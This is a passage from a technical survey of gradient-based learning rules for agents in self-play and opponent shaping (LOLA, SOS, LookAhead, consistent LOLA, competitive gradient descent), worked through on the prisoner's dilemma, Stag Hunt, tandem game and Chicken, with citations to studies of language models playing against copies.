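| Cooperate, cooperate | −1, −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
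| Cooperate, defect | −3, 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, −3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | −2, −2 | +1 | +2 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The averages are a/4 = −¼ and (a + b)/4 = +¼, where the factor of ¼ is the slope of the cooperation probability with respect to the policy's parameter. The same four games therefore push the policy toward defection under the first weighting and toward cooperation under the second. When one return multiplies both seats' gradients, the gradients cancel in games where the seats make different moves, so the learner in effect compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

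*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in ordinary self-play with any number of agents, the usual gradient for a shared policy equals the gradient for one randomly chosen agent while all the others keep the current policy. The paper calls the natural end points of this training "shared equilibria", which are policies from which no agent would gain by deviating alone.

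The convergence proof requires a bounded measure of skill. Whenever a new policy does better against the old one than the old one does against itself, the new policy must have more of this skill. The one-round prisoner's dilemma meets this condition if skill is the probability of defecting, so the theorem implies that self-play converges to mutual defection there. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reported a similar result for the repeated game, where standard self-play with memory-one policies reliably found cooperation only when the payoffs made it the dominant choice, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

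Developers now train language models with the same rule. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) have one model play both sides of three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. A system prompt tells the model which player it is. Each player's return multiplies the log-probability gradients of that player's turns only, so the training follows a, averaged over the two roles. The method also subtracts a running average of each role's past returns, which reduces noise from built-in advantages, such as moving first, without changing the gradient's average direction. Without this step, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. A single baseline for both roles would add noise but leave the average gradient unchanged, provided it does not depend on the current action, although *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a paper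 on social language agents that describes the same scheme, warns that it would bias the gradient.

Liu and colleagues could not have used the joint return in zero-sum games, because the two returns always add up to zero and weighting every turn by their sum would teach the model nothing. *Best Response Shaping* proves the corresponding result that the joint gradient is zero in any symmetric zero-sum game. Weighting every turn by the first player's return would be worse, because it would reward the model for losing whenever it played second.

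Own-seat credit also gives the naive rule the derivative it was missing, the one with respect to a single player's parameters. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* obtains this derivative by varying one player's strategy while the others keep the shared one, then evaluating the result where all the strategies coincide. For two players, this gives a.

The same method works for learners that take account of their opponent. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) mentions that its own opponent-aware method can run with a single model by giving each seat a temporary copy of θ, calculating the two updates as if the players were separate, and averaging the results. If a LOLA learner did this in a symmetric game, both updates would have the expected value a + ηc(a + b), and so would their average. Two LOLA seats can therefore share every parameter and still defect in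 the one-round dilemma.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents a shaping method that partly accounts for shared parameters. It studies games with hidden roles, where players must guess who is on their side. All agents share one network that takes the agent's role as an input. The shaping term measures how the network's parameters affect what others will believe about an agent's role, and how much those beliefs are worth to the agent. The proof that beliefs carry the whole effect on the opponent assumes that the opponent's response to each role does not depend on the shaper's parameters. This assumption fails when both use the same network, since every update also changes those responses. The shaping term omits that change, so it misses part of the effect through the other seat.

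### Own return or joint return

The joint gradient is the slope of a player's own return when both seats change together. It is also the slope of the two players' summed return when only one seat changes. Differentiating V(x, y) + V(y, x) with respect to x alone gives V₁(x, y) + V₂(y, x), which equals a + b when x = y = θ. *Best Response Shaping* proves a version of this for policy gradients in symmetric games, where weighting both seats' actions by one return is equivalent to self-play in which the players share their rewards.

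People who favour a + b for copies rely on the first reading. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should model itself as part of the world it predicts. It can then learn about other agents from its own behaviour, because agents that share a base model or have arrived at similar solutions tend to act alike. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, the agent expects the twin to make the same choice it does. It therefore expects −1 from cooperating and −2 from defecting, so it cooperates to get the higher reward for itself.

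Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so it recommends defection, because an agent's choice to cooperate does not make its twin cooperate.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the evidential view to players that are only partly alike. A similarity score s gives the probability, from one player's point of view, that the other will make the same change of strategy. If the parameters are action probabilities, the return from changing θ to θ′ is V(θ′, sθ′ + (1 − s)θ), and its slope at θ′ = θ is

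a + sb.

With s = 0 this is the naive gradient, and with s = 1 it is the joint gradient. In the one-round dilemma it equals −1 + 2s, so it favours cooperation when s is above ½, the same threshold that Kundu and colleagues give for their version of the game. In LOLA, the weight w takes the place of s. At η = 0.1 in the Stag Hunt, w is about 0.29, so LOLA copies update as if any change one makes had a 29 per cent chance of being made by the other too. However, w comes from a prediction about learning, not from similarity.

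Kundu and colleagues also prove that exact copies in equilibrium must play the best strategy that all of them can share. A learner that follows the joint gradient is not guaranteed to find that strategy, because it can stop at a local optimum. In the Stag Hunt, copies that start below p = 0.375 converge to hare and get 3 each, although they would get 4 each if they all played stag.

The same study gave nine language models a similarity score before a one-round dilemma. Six always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, when it did so 70 per cent of the time, but never cooperated at the highest scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when it supposedly came from comparing random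 coin tosses, which is very poor evidence of similarity. A model that reasons like this could treat a stranger as its copy and let the stranger exploit it.

The dispute between the two decision theories matters most for copies with separate parameters. If the parameters are tied, one update causes both seats to change, so a causal reasoner choosing θ should also use a + b. The joint return of the two seats is then twice either seat's own return.

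The stronger objection is that the trained policy has learned to maximise a joint return, as in the second reading, and may do badly once the other seat has different parameters. In the one-round dilemma, training with the joint gradient leads both seats to cooperate. If one seat then gets its own parameters and learns naively, its gradient is still −1, so it moves to defection, gaining 1 and leaving the other seat with a return of −3.

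Games in which all players always receive the same payoff do not have this problem, because a = b and the joint gradient is twice the naive one. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* proves that if a shared strategy is a local optimum among shared strategies, no single player can improve the payoff by deviating, however large the deviation. Tying can still lower the payoff in such games. In one of the paper's examples, two taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups of passengers and 1 if they both go to the same group. If they must share a strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. A role label, like the one in SPIRAL's prompts, would let a shared network send the taxis to different groups.

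*Best Response Shaping* points out a further weakness of the joint gradient in repeated dilemmas: maximising the collective return leads to constant cooperation, which gives a self-interested opponent no reason to cooperate. Its method therefore trains the agent mainly against a "detective", an opponent that learns to respond as well as possible to the agent's policy, and uses the joint gradient only as an addition. In a six-round iterated dilemma, the full method learned tit-for-tat. Without the joint gradient, the agents learned to defect first and then copy the opponent's last move, so two of them would defect throughout. In the Coin Game, agents from the full method scored 0.33 against themselves, close to the 0.34 of unconditional cooperators, while POLA agents scored 0.23. Against an opponent that always defected, POLA agents did better, scoring −0.03 compared with −0.11 for the full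 method. The joint gradient thus helped the agents cooperate with themselves, and training against the detective gave them a reason to retaliate.

Cooperation can also continue after the players stop sharing parameters, if their policies respond to similarity. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player sees a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ. Suppose that cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each policy cooperates if the measured difference is at most its threshold, and the measurement adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the true gap between the thresholds. With both thresholds at 1, the players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20 per cent of the time and gains 0.2. But the policies now differ by 0.1, so the other player defects 10 per cent of the time and the first player loses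 0.3. Even a player that maximizes only its own return therefore does better to keep its threshold at 1.

The paper tested this with neural networks in a more complex one-round dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −5. Training began with an objective that added V(θ, θ) to the return against a randomly generated opponent. The gradient of V(θ, θ) is the joint gradient a + b, so this stage taught the networks to cooperate with copies. Two separately trained networks then took turns improving their own returns against each other. They quickly became less cooperative, but 26 of 28 runs settled in a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average return over all runs was −2.77. Without the first stage, the average was −5.26.

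*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also distinguishes the agents that play from the principals who design them, which settles much of the disagreement about a + b. A principal who controls both seats, such as a manufacturer with a fleet of identical cars, loses nothing by following the joint gradient. Two principals who control one seat each are in an ordinary strategic situation. In the one-round dilemma, either could gain 1 by replacing its cooperative copy with a defector, unless the other principal's policy can detect the change and respond.

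## When two shapers push each other the wrong way: the tandem game, Chicken and Stable Opponent Shaping

LOLA's correction helps equal copies in the Stag Hunt because the cross-derivative there is positive. The cross-derivative is negative in games where one player's effort makes the other's less worthwhile, or where one player's aggression gives the other a reason to back down. In those games, the correction moves the copies against the joint gradient.

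### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues invented the tandem game to show the damage this can do. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push on their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if the forces roughly cancel, so that x + y is near zero, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The two losses, which the riders try to minimise, are

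(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y.

If s = x + y, the slope of each rider's loss in its own force is 2s − 2, so naive learners can stop anywhere on the line s = 1, where every point is a stable fixed point. Equal copies stop at x = y = ½, with a loss of 0 each. They could do better, because when their forces change together, each rider's loss is s² − s, which reaches its minimum of −0.25 at s = ½.

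LOLA copies end up on the other side of the naive line. Reversing the sign of the losses turns them into returns, with a = 2 − 2s, b = −2s and c = −2. The LOLA gradient for equal copies, a + ηc(a + b), then becomes

2(1 − 2η) − 2(1 − 4η)s,

which is zero at s = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η). At a look-ahead rate of 0.1 this is 4/3, and each rider's loss is 0.44. If the learner differentiates through the predicted step directly instead of using the first-order expansion, the resting line moves only a little. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gives the formula for this exact version, s = (1 − 2η + 4η²)/(1 − 2η)².

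| Rule, equal copies, η = 0.1 | x + y at rest | Loss of each player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint gradient | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Naive | 1 | 0 |
| Original LOLA, no look-ahead term | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.3125 | 0.41 |
| First-order LOLA, both terms | 1.333 | 0.44 |

This happens even if the copies' parameters differ. Both riders' updates depend only on s, so they are always equal, and the gap between x and y never changes. From any pair of starting forces, two first-order LOLA learners therefore each finish exactly 0.44 worse off than two naive learners would.

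A smaller look-ahead rate shrinks the damage, and a larger one makes it much worse. At η = 0.2 the first-order copies rest at s = 3 with a loss of 6 each. From η = ¼ upwards they never settle, and both go on pedalling harder without limit. (Letcher and colleagues state that the resting value of s exceeds 1 for every positive rate, which is true only below ¼, but their conclusion survives because the copies cannot converge above it.)

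### Why the correction has the wrong sign

At the naive resting point, s = 1, the joint gradient is −2, so both riders would gain by easing off together. LOLA's correction multiplies this gradient by ηc = −0.2, giving +0.4. The learner pedals harder because it predicts that a naive partner will respond to the excess total force by pedalling less. Its copy makes the same prediction and also pedals harder. Both riders keep increasing their force until, at s = 4/3, the ordinary penalty for a high total outweighs the benefit each expects from the other pedalling less.

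The weight w that LOLA copies give to the other seat is ηc/(1 + ηc), which here equals −0.2/0.8 = −¼. Each copy behaves as if any change it makes would be accompanied by a change a quarter as large in the opposite direction from the other copy, when in fact the other makes the same change.

Willi and colleagues prove that learners with mutually consistent models of each other can also fail to stay at the stable fixed points of the tandem game, so this "arrogant" behaviour does not come only from mistaking a LOLA learner for a naive one.

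The same behaviour works very well against a naive learner, which is the opponent that LOLA assumes. Suppose a first-order LOLA learner with η = 0.1 rides with a naive learner that uses the same step size δ. The LOLA gradient is 1.6 − 1.2s and the naive one is 2 − 2s. The total settles at s = 1.125, where the gradients are +0.25 and −0.25, so at every step the LOLA learner pedals 0.25δ harder and the naive learner 0.25δ less. The LOLA learner's loss falls forever while its partner's rises. Two LOLA learners can't exploit each other this way because neither gives way.

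### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each chooses to swerve or to go straight. The payoffs here are those that Willi and colleagues use: 0 each if both swerve, −1 for swerving and +1 for going straight if only one swerves, and −100 each if neither does. If the two players swerve with probabilities p and q, the first player's return is

V(p, q) = −100 + 99p + 101q − 100pq.

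For equal copies, a = 99 − 100p, b = 101 − 100p and c = −100. The joint gradient is 200(1 − p), so copies that follow it learn to swerve every time and get 0. Naive copies stop at p = 0.99, where crashes are rare enough that going straight has the same expected payoff as swerving, and each copy gets −0.01.

With η as low as 0.01, the LOLA gradient is 100p − 101, where p is the probability of swerving. This is negative at every p, so two equal copies learn to go straight and get −100 each. The same happens at any η above about 0.005. At p = ½, the naive gradient is +49, the look-ahead term is −49 and the shaping term is −51. A naive driver would add 0.01 × (99 − 100p) to its probability of swerving, which takes it to exactly 0.99 from any starting p. Each copy therefore predicts that the other will swerve 99 per cent of the time after its next update, and that a little more aggression will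 make swerving even more likely. It predicts this even when both are already driving straight at each other.

Copies with separate parameters sometimes avoid crashing. If one starts at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, with the same look-ahead rate of 0.01 and small steps, the more cautious driver learns to swerve and the bolder one to go straight. If they start at 0.55 and 0.45, both end up going straight.

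In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) ran LOLA against LOLA with the same payoffs, random starting policies and 100 updates. The average return was −85.96. The two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the pairs must have crashed about 86 per cent of the time. Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged +0.94 and the naive learner −0.97, while two naive learners averaged about 0. Lu and colleagues report that after a single update against most random policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes a language model that learns the same tactic in repeated Chicken. It sharply cuts its rate of swerving early in training, which forces a learning opponent into the equilibrium the shaper prefers.

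The outcome also depends on how the policy is parameterised and whether LOLA is exact or first-order. Willi and colleagues store each policy as the log-odds of swerving, and at high look-ahead rates they find that first-order LOLA crashes while exact LOLA swerves. This was the only game in which they saw the two versions behave differently. Suppose two copies start at p = ½ with η = 0.5. The predicted naive update adds about 6.1 to the opponent's log-odds, which would raise its probability of swerving to 0.998. First-order LOLA extrapolates linearly from the slope at ½, which in effect gives the opponent a probability of 2.03. Its gradient is −66, compared with −0.5 for exact LOLA. A step of half that size takes the log-odds to −33, where the probability barely changes with the parameter, so the learner cannot recover. Exact LOLA takes a small step and can still correct itself, but it does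 not prevent crashes in general, since the formula that Lu and colleagues give for their crashing LOLA learners is the exact one.

### Removing the shaping term: LookAhead

Only the shaping term in the LOLA gradient can move the copies off the fixed points. The naive gradient is zero there by definition, and so is the look-ahead term, because an opponent whose own gradient is zero will not move. Without the shaping term, the rule is what Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead, which is older than LOLA. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, added the same kind of prediction to gradient ascent and proved that the resulting method converges to Nash equilibria in a restricted class of games.

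A LookAhead learner still evaluates its return at the opponent's predicted position, y + Δy, but treats Δy as a constant when it differentiates. Programmers do this with a "stop-gradient" operation, which leaves a number unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. LookAhead therefore also corrects the timing error in LOLA's objective.

For equal copies with one parameter each, the LookAhead gradient is (1 + ηc)a. It has the same zeros as the naive gradient, so in the tandem game the copies rest at s = 1 with a loss of 0. But it gives the other seat no weight, and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma LookAhead learners mostly defect.

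### Stable Opponent Shaping

Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, mixes the two rules. Letcher and colleagues define a partial stop-gradient that lets through a fraction p of the derivative of Δy and blocks the rest. (From here on, p is this fraction, not a probability.) The predicted position stays the same, and only the credit for influencing it changes. Let G be the list of both players' LookAhead gradients and S the list of their shaping terms. The update direction is

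G + pS,

which is LookAhead at p = 0 and LOLA at p = 1. No fixed positive value of p would be enough, since any constant amount of shaping moves the players off the fixed points. SOS instead recalculates p at every learning step from two rules and uses whichever value is smaller.

The alignment rule keeps the update from turning against LookAhead. If S and G point in broadly the same direction, so that their dot product S·G is zero or positive, the rule allows p = 1. Otherwise it sets

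p₁ = min{1, −κ‖G‖² / (S·G)},

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The dot product of the update with G is then at least (1 − κ)‖G‖².

The fading rule sets p₂ = ‖ξ‖² if ‖ξ‖, the length of the list of naive gradients ξ, is below a threshold τ, also between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it sets p₂ = 1.

Suppose two SOS learners start at LOLA's resting point in the tandem game, with η = 0.1 and κ = τ = 0.5. Each rider's G is −0.53 and S is +0.53 at that point, so the alignment rule gives p = 0.5 and the riders start to ease off. By the time s has fallen to 1.1, the fading rule determines p, which is 0.08 there and 0.0008 at s = 1.01. Shaping fades much faster than the distance to s = 1, where the riders settle.

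### What the theorems cover

Letcher and colleagues prove three results about SOS, all for sufficiently small step sizes and whatever the values of κ and τ.

If SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game. The update must go to zero as SOS approaches a limit, and under the alignment rule this can happen only if G also goes to zero. For a small enough look-ahead rate, G is zero only where the naive gradients are zero.

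SOS also converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one. Near the point, p equals ‖ξ‖², which is so flat that the shaping term has no first-order effect, and SOS behaves like LookAhead. The proof then has to show that LookAhead moves the players toward the point from every direction. In some directions, the curvature of the losses is enough. In others, naive learners would only circle the point, as in matching pennies, but the look-ahead term adds an inward pull proportional to η. *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, 2018) had already proved local convergence for LookAhead.

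Finally, when the starting parameters are random, SOS has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle, which is a fixed point that the naive dynamics move the players away from in at least one direction.

The results assume exact gradients and losses that are three times continuously differentiable. Local convergence also requires the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each player's gradient changes with every parameter, to be invertible at the fixed point. Otherwise, there can be directions in which the gradients do not push the parameters back toward the fixed point. The tandem game's matrix has 2 in every entry and is not invertible, because the riders can move along the line s = 1 without changing either gradient. The local convergence theorem therefore does not apply to the tandem game, even though that game motivated the method. SOS still converges there, to a point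 on the line that depends on the starting point.

The theorem that SOS avoids strict saddles leaves out a set of starting points with probability zero, which includes those where both copies have equal parameters. In Chicken, the point where both players swerve with probability 0.99 is a strict saddle, since even a tiny difference between the players grows until one swerves and the other goes straight. SOS copies that start equal and use exact gradients never develop such a difference, so at low look-ahead rates they converge to the saddle and stay there.

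The requirement that the look-ahead rate η be "sufficiently small" can also be severe. In Chicken, with the probability of swerving as the parameter, the LookAhead gradient for equal copies is (1 − 100η)a. Above η = 0.01 it points the opposite way from the naive gradient, and the alignment rule then keeps SOS pointing the wrong way too. From any starting probability below 0.99, the copies learn to go straight and crash. These crashes begin at only twice the look-ahead rate at which they begin with LOLA. Hutter also saw crashes in experiments with first-order SOS. He explains that when both players are going straight, LookAhead predicts that the other will start swerving, and SOS measures its alignment against LookAhead instead of the naive gradient. Willi and colleagues also found that SOS crashes in Chicken at high rates.

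No refinement can extend local convergence to every game and every starting point. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructs a two-player game with only one point where the gradients are zero, and both players could improve on that point by moving in any direction. A learning rule that avoids such points, and stops only where the gradients are zero, must either cycle or run off to infinite losses. In a related zero-sum game, he proves that LOLA, LookAhead and SOS all cycle forever from almost every start when their step sizes are small. He leaves open whether this happens in the large games that people care about.

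### Three experiments

In their 300-run comparison on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues ran SOS with a step size of 1, κ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. Its returns and final policies were almost identical to LOLA's, while learners using two other methods designed for stability mostly defected. They deliberately kept the threshold τ low because permanent defection is also a fixed point, and a higher threshold could have switched off the shaping while the learners were drifting toward it.

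They also ran the tandem game 300 times, with random starts and a rate of 0.1. SOS learners averaged a loss of 0 and LOLA learners 4/9, matching the calculation for equal copies. The value of p fell as the SOS learners approached the line.

The third experiment used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network, the generator, produces artificial data and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish it from real data. The two networks have different tasks, so this is not self-play, but it tests whether the method works with more than a handful of parameters. The data came from several separate clusters, and each network had six layers of 384 units. The usual failure is for the generator to cover one cluster at a time and switch between them, and naive learning did this throughout. SOS and LOLA covered all the clusters within 8,000 iterations, while LookAhead was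 only starting to add further clusters by then. This fits the algebra, because the look-ahead and shaping terms are equal in a zero-sum game, so LookAhead has half of LOLA's correction. SOS had a slight lead over LOLA between 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, which Letcher and colleagues say may be due to random sampling. The difference was clearer after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, when LOLA often drifted away from the correct distribution and SOS did not.

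### How p changes the effective episode

In SOS, p scales the part of the learner's gradient that accounts for how the current policy affects the next episode through the opponent's learning. Far from any fixed point, p can be 1, and the learner then accounts for the same consequences as LOLA. As the players approach a fixed point, p falls toward zero and the learner stops accounting for its policy's effect on its copy's next update, although the copy still responds to that policy. The effective episode therefore changes during training, even though the game and the players' influence on each other stay the same.

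The fading rule reduces the shaping term only near a fixed point, but the alignment rule can reduce it anywhere. When each player has one parameter, the alignment rule stops equal copies from ever moving in the opposite direction from LookAhead. In the Stag Hunt at p(stag) = 0.6 and η = 0.1, the LookAhead gradient is −0.84 and the shaping term is +0.96, so LOLA moves slowly toward stag. SOS with κ = 0.5 cuts the shaping term to 0.42 and moves toward hare. In preventing arrogance, the alignment rule also blocks cooperation here. SOS copies reach joint stag only if they start with p(stag) above 0.75, the same threshold as for naive copies.

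The iterated dilemma avoids this because its policies have several parameters. In the simplified version, a is the chance of cooperating after the opponent cooperates, and b is the chance after the opponent defects. At the start, the LookAhead gradient lowers a by γ(½ − η) and b by γ(½ + η), while the shaping term raises a and lowers b by 4γη each. Their dot product, 8γ²η², is positive, so the alignment rule leaves the shaping term at full strength. SOS can produce reciprocity because becoming more reciprocal does not directly oppose becoming less cooperative.

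Losing the credit altogether would matter even after the copies have learned to cooperate. Hutter studied a one-round dilemma in which each player can predict the other's move and respond to it, which makes a kind of tit-for-tat possible without repetition. Naive learners that started close to this policy cooperated for a few hundred steps, then drifted into cooperating unconditionally, which gave their opponents a reason to defect. LOLA learners kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps. SOS pairs generally did too, since their shaping returns whenever the gradients grow. At a look-ahead rate of 1, SOS pairs finished with an average score of 27.0 and LOLA pairs with 28.8, where full mutual cooperation scores 30.

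### Choosing a rule for one's own copy

When both players in the tandem game use the same rule, SOS does better than LOLA, so a designer who controls both players can choose SOS. Designers who each control one player may still prefer LOLA. Hutter had the two rules play each other in this game, using the exact versions and a rate of 0.1. The LOLA learner exploited the SOS learner, which eases off whenever the total force is too high, much as a naive learner does. The two designers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because LOLA is the better choice against either rule, but both do worse if they both choose LOLA than if they both choose SOS.

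Hutter also had to change how SOS calculates p. In the original method, both players use the same p, which depends on both players' gradients and so requires some coordination. Identical copies would calculate the same value anyway, but independent players with different parameters would not, so he had each player calculate its own.

The look-ahead rate is also a strategic choice. In Hutter's one-round dilemma, LOLA pairs that both used a rate of 3 averaged 29.8, and neither learner could gain much by changing its rate. He then tried the same kind of mutual prediction in Chicken, where the payoffs were 30 each if both swerved, 40 and 0 if only one did, and −30 each for a crash. A LOLA learner with a rate of 3 averaged 33.0 against one with a rate of 1, which averaged 9.8. When both used 3, they averaged 21.2, barely more than the 20 that naive pairs average when one player always swerves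 and the other always goes straight. With the first-order versions and high enough rates, LOLA pairs and SOS pairs both crashed.

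## Learners that model their copy correctly: higher-order and consistent LOLA

When two LOLA learners play each other, each predicts that the other will take a naive step, but both take LOLA steps. Stable Opponent Shaping limits the harm by cutting back the shaping term, but it still predicts a naive step. Another approach is to correct the prediction. Letcher had suggested that LOLA leaves the stable fixed points of games such as the tandem game because its prediction is wrong, so a learner that predicts correctly might stop overshooting and still shape its opponent.

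### Predicting one level further

The simplest repair is to predict a LOLA step instead of a naive one. Foerster and colleagues call this second-order LOLA, and the same substitution can continue indefinitely. Let hₙ(x, y) be the step that a learner of order n at x takes against an opponent at y. If h₋₁ = 0 stands for an opponent that does not move, then

hₙ₊₁(x, y) = η · d/dx V(x, y + hₙ(y, x)).

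Order 0 is naive learning, order 1 is exact LOLA, and order 2 assumes the opponent uses LOLA. The derivative also acts on the x inside hₙ, so each further order needs one more derivative of V. Second-order LOLA needs third derivatives, which are very noisy when a learner estimates them from sampled play.

Foerster and colleagues therefore tested second-order LOLA only with exact returns, in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary LOLA learners scored −1.04 each. When a second-order learner played a LOLA learner, both did worse, scoring −1.17 and −1.14 respectively. Against a naive learner, the second-order learner scored −1.46, compared with −1.28 for a LOLA learner. Foerster and colleagues concluded that LOLA learners had no reason to keep moving to higher orders.

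The result against LOLA is surprising, because the second-order learner modeled its opponent's update rule correctly and the LOLA learner did not. But it comes from one game at one step size, and the experiment never paired two second-order learners. In self-play they would also have been wrong about each other because, as Cooijmans and colleagues point out, a higher-order learner always assumes that its opponent is one order below itself.

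The error would disappear in the limit if the steps settled down as n increased. Willi and colleagues call this limit infinite-order LOLA, and they show that it does not always exist. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the step for either rider is

hₙ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y).

On the line x + y = 1, where naive riders do not change their force, a LOLA rider adds 4 to its force, a second-order rider adds 12 and a third-order rider adds 28. At this learning rate, each of these riders expects that pedalling 1 harder will make the other pedal 2 less, which would lower the total force. The higher the total a rider predicts, the harder it pedals. Each higher-order rider predicts a higher total because it expects the other to add as much force as a rider one order below would.

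Lower learning rates avoid this. If s = x + y and the step of order n is Aₙ + Bₙs, the slopes satisfy Bₙ₊₁ = −2η(1 + Bₙ)², which converges only if the learning rate η is below ⅜.

### Two rules that fit each other

Willi and colleagues replace the recursion with a direct definition of where it should end. Suppose that the first player uses the update rule f and the second uses g. In a symmetric game, the two rules are consistent if, for every x and y,

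f(x, y) = η · d/dx V(x, y + g(y, x)) and

g(y, x) = η · d/dy V(y, x + f(x, y)).

In consistent LOLA, each player takes the LOLA step against the update rule that the other actually uses. If higher-order LOLA and its derivatives converge, the limit satisfies the consistency equations. These equations can also have solutions when higher-order LOLA diverges.

Consistent LOLA, or COLA, searches for a solution with two neural networks, one representing f and the other g. Each takes both players' parameters as input and outputs one player's update. The training program draws random pairs of policies, compares the two sides of each equation, and adjusts the networks' weights to reduce the difference, which Willi and colleagues call the consistency loss. Once the loss stops falling, the program freezes the weights and uses the networks to train a pair of policies in the game.

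Training the networks needs only second derivatives, however many levels of mutual prediction the solution represents. The right-hand side of each equation contains one derivative with respect to a player's parameters, and training adds one with respect to the network's weights. The networks can also be small. For games with polynomial losses, such as the tandem game, each had one hidden layer of 8 units.

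However, Lee and colleagues note that COLA needs the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, and that each new game requires new networks. In self-play, a designer who controls both learners can supply all of this.

### The tandem game with a correct model

The tandem game is simple enough to solve the consistency equations by hand. Suppose both riders use the same linear rule, A + Bs. Each then expects the total force after the other's step to be A + (1 + B)s, so the step that reduces its predicted loss is

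2η[1 − (1 + B)(A + (1 + B)s)].

For the rule to be consistent, this must equal A + Bs at every s. Matching the coefficients gives

B = −2η(1 + B)² and A = 2η / [1 + 2η(1 + B)].

At η = 0.1, the equation for B becomes B² + 7B + 1 = 0, with solutions of about −0.146 and −6.854. When B is about −0.146, A is about 0.171 and each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by about 0.71, so the riders settle at s = −A/B, or about 1.17. When B is about −6.854, the multiplier is about −12.7, so the riders move back and forth in ever larger swings.

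| Rule, equal copies, η = 0.1 | x + y at rest | Loss of each player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 |
| Order 1 (exact LOLA) | 1.313 | 0.41 |
| Order 2 | 1.122 | 0.14 |
| Order 3 | 1.190 | 0.23 |
| Order 4 | 1.164 | 0.19 |
| Consistent | 1.171 | 0.20 |

Modelling the copy correctly removes only about half of LOLA's loss. Successive orders of LOLA fall on alternate sides of the consistent solution because a rider pedals harder when it expects the other to reduce its force more. For each extra unit of total force, a naive rider reduces its step by 0.2, a second-order rider by 0.152 and a LOLA rider by 0.128. LOLA riders expect to face naive riders, so they overshoot more than second-order riders, who expect to face LOLA riders.

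At any positive rate η, the stable solution has a total of s = (1 + √(1 + 8η))/2, and each equal copy has a loss of exactly 2η. This total is always above 1, the total at the game's fixed points, so the consistent riders never stay at those points. Willi and colleagues prove that no consistent pair of linear rules, even if the riders use different ones, can preserve more than one of the tandem game's infinitely many stable fixed points.

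The overshoot remains because each rider still gets credit for making the other pedal less. At the resting point, a consistent rider acts as if pedalling 1 harder would make the other pedal 0.146 less, compared with 0.2 for a LOLA rider, who expects a naive partner. The consistent rider's figure accurately describes how the copy's rule responds. But the copy has the same incentive to push, and equal copies change their forces together and in the same direction.

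Economists have long studied a similar condition under the name of conjectural variations, a player's beliefs about how others will react if it changes its behaviour. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (2023) traces the idea to work from the 1920s and 1930s. For two-player games with quadratic costs, the paper characterises the equilibria in which each player's strategy matches its opponent's conjecture.

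### Competitive gradient descent predicts the step but does not shape it

A formula that gave infinite-order LOLA directly would make COLA's networks unnecessary, and *Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) seemed for a time to provide one. At every learning step, its method builds a simplified version of the game that keeps each player's own gradient and the interaction between the two players' moves, and adds a penalty for large steps. The players then take the steps that form the Nash equilibrium of this simplified game.

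For equal copies with one parameter each, let a again be the slope of a player's return in its own parameter and c the cross-derivative. If the other player moves by Δ, the best step is η(a + cΔ). In equilibrium both players move by Δ, so

Δ = ηa / (1 − ηc) = ηa(1 + ηc + η²c² + …),

where the series is valid if ηc is between −1 and 1. Schäfer and Anandkumar interpreted it as a chain of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks, and wrote that it would recover higher-order LOLA.

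Willi and colleagues prove that the series expansion of competitive gradient descent does not give higher-order LOLA. The first two terms of the series give LookAhead, which is LOLA without its shaping term, and the full series gives higher-order LookAhead. The slope b, which measures how much a player gains from a change in the other's parameter, does not appear in the formula. In the tandem game, competitive gradient descent therefore comes to rest on the same line as naive learning, with the same loss of 0. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it defects even at a look-ahead rate of 1.

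In the simplified game, each player's prediction of the other's step is correct, as in COLA. But a player that uses competitive gradient descent treats the predicted step as fixed when it chooses its own. A COLA learner also predicts how the other player's step would change if its own parameters were different, and a learner needs this second prediction to shape a copy.

### Several rules can be consistent

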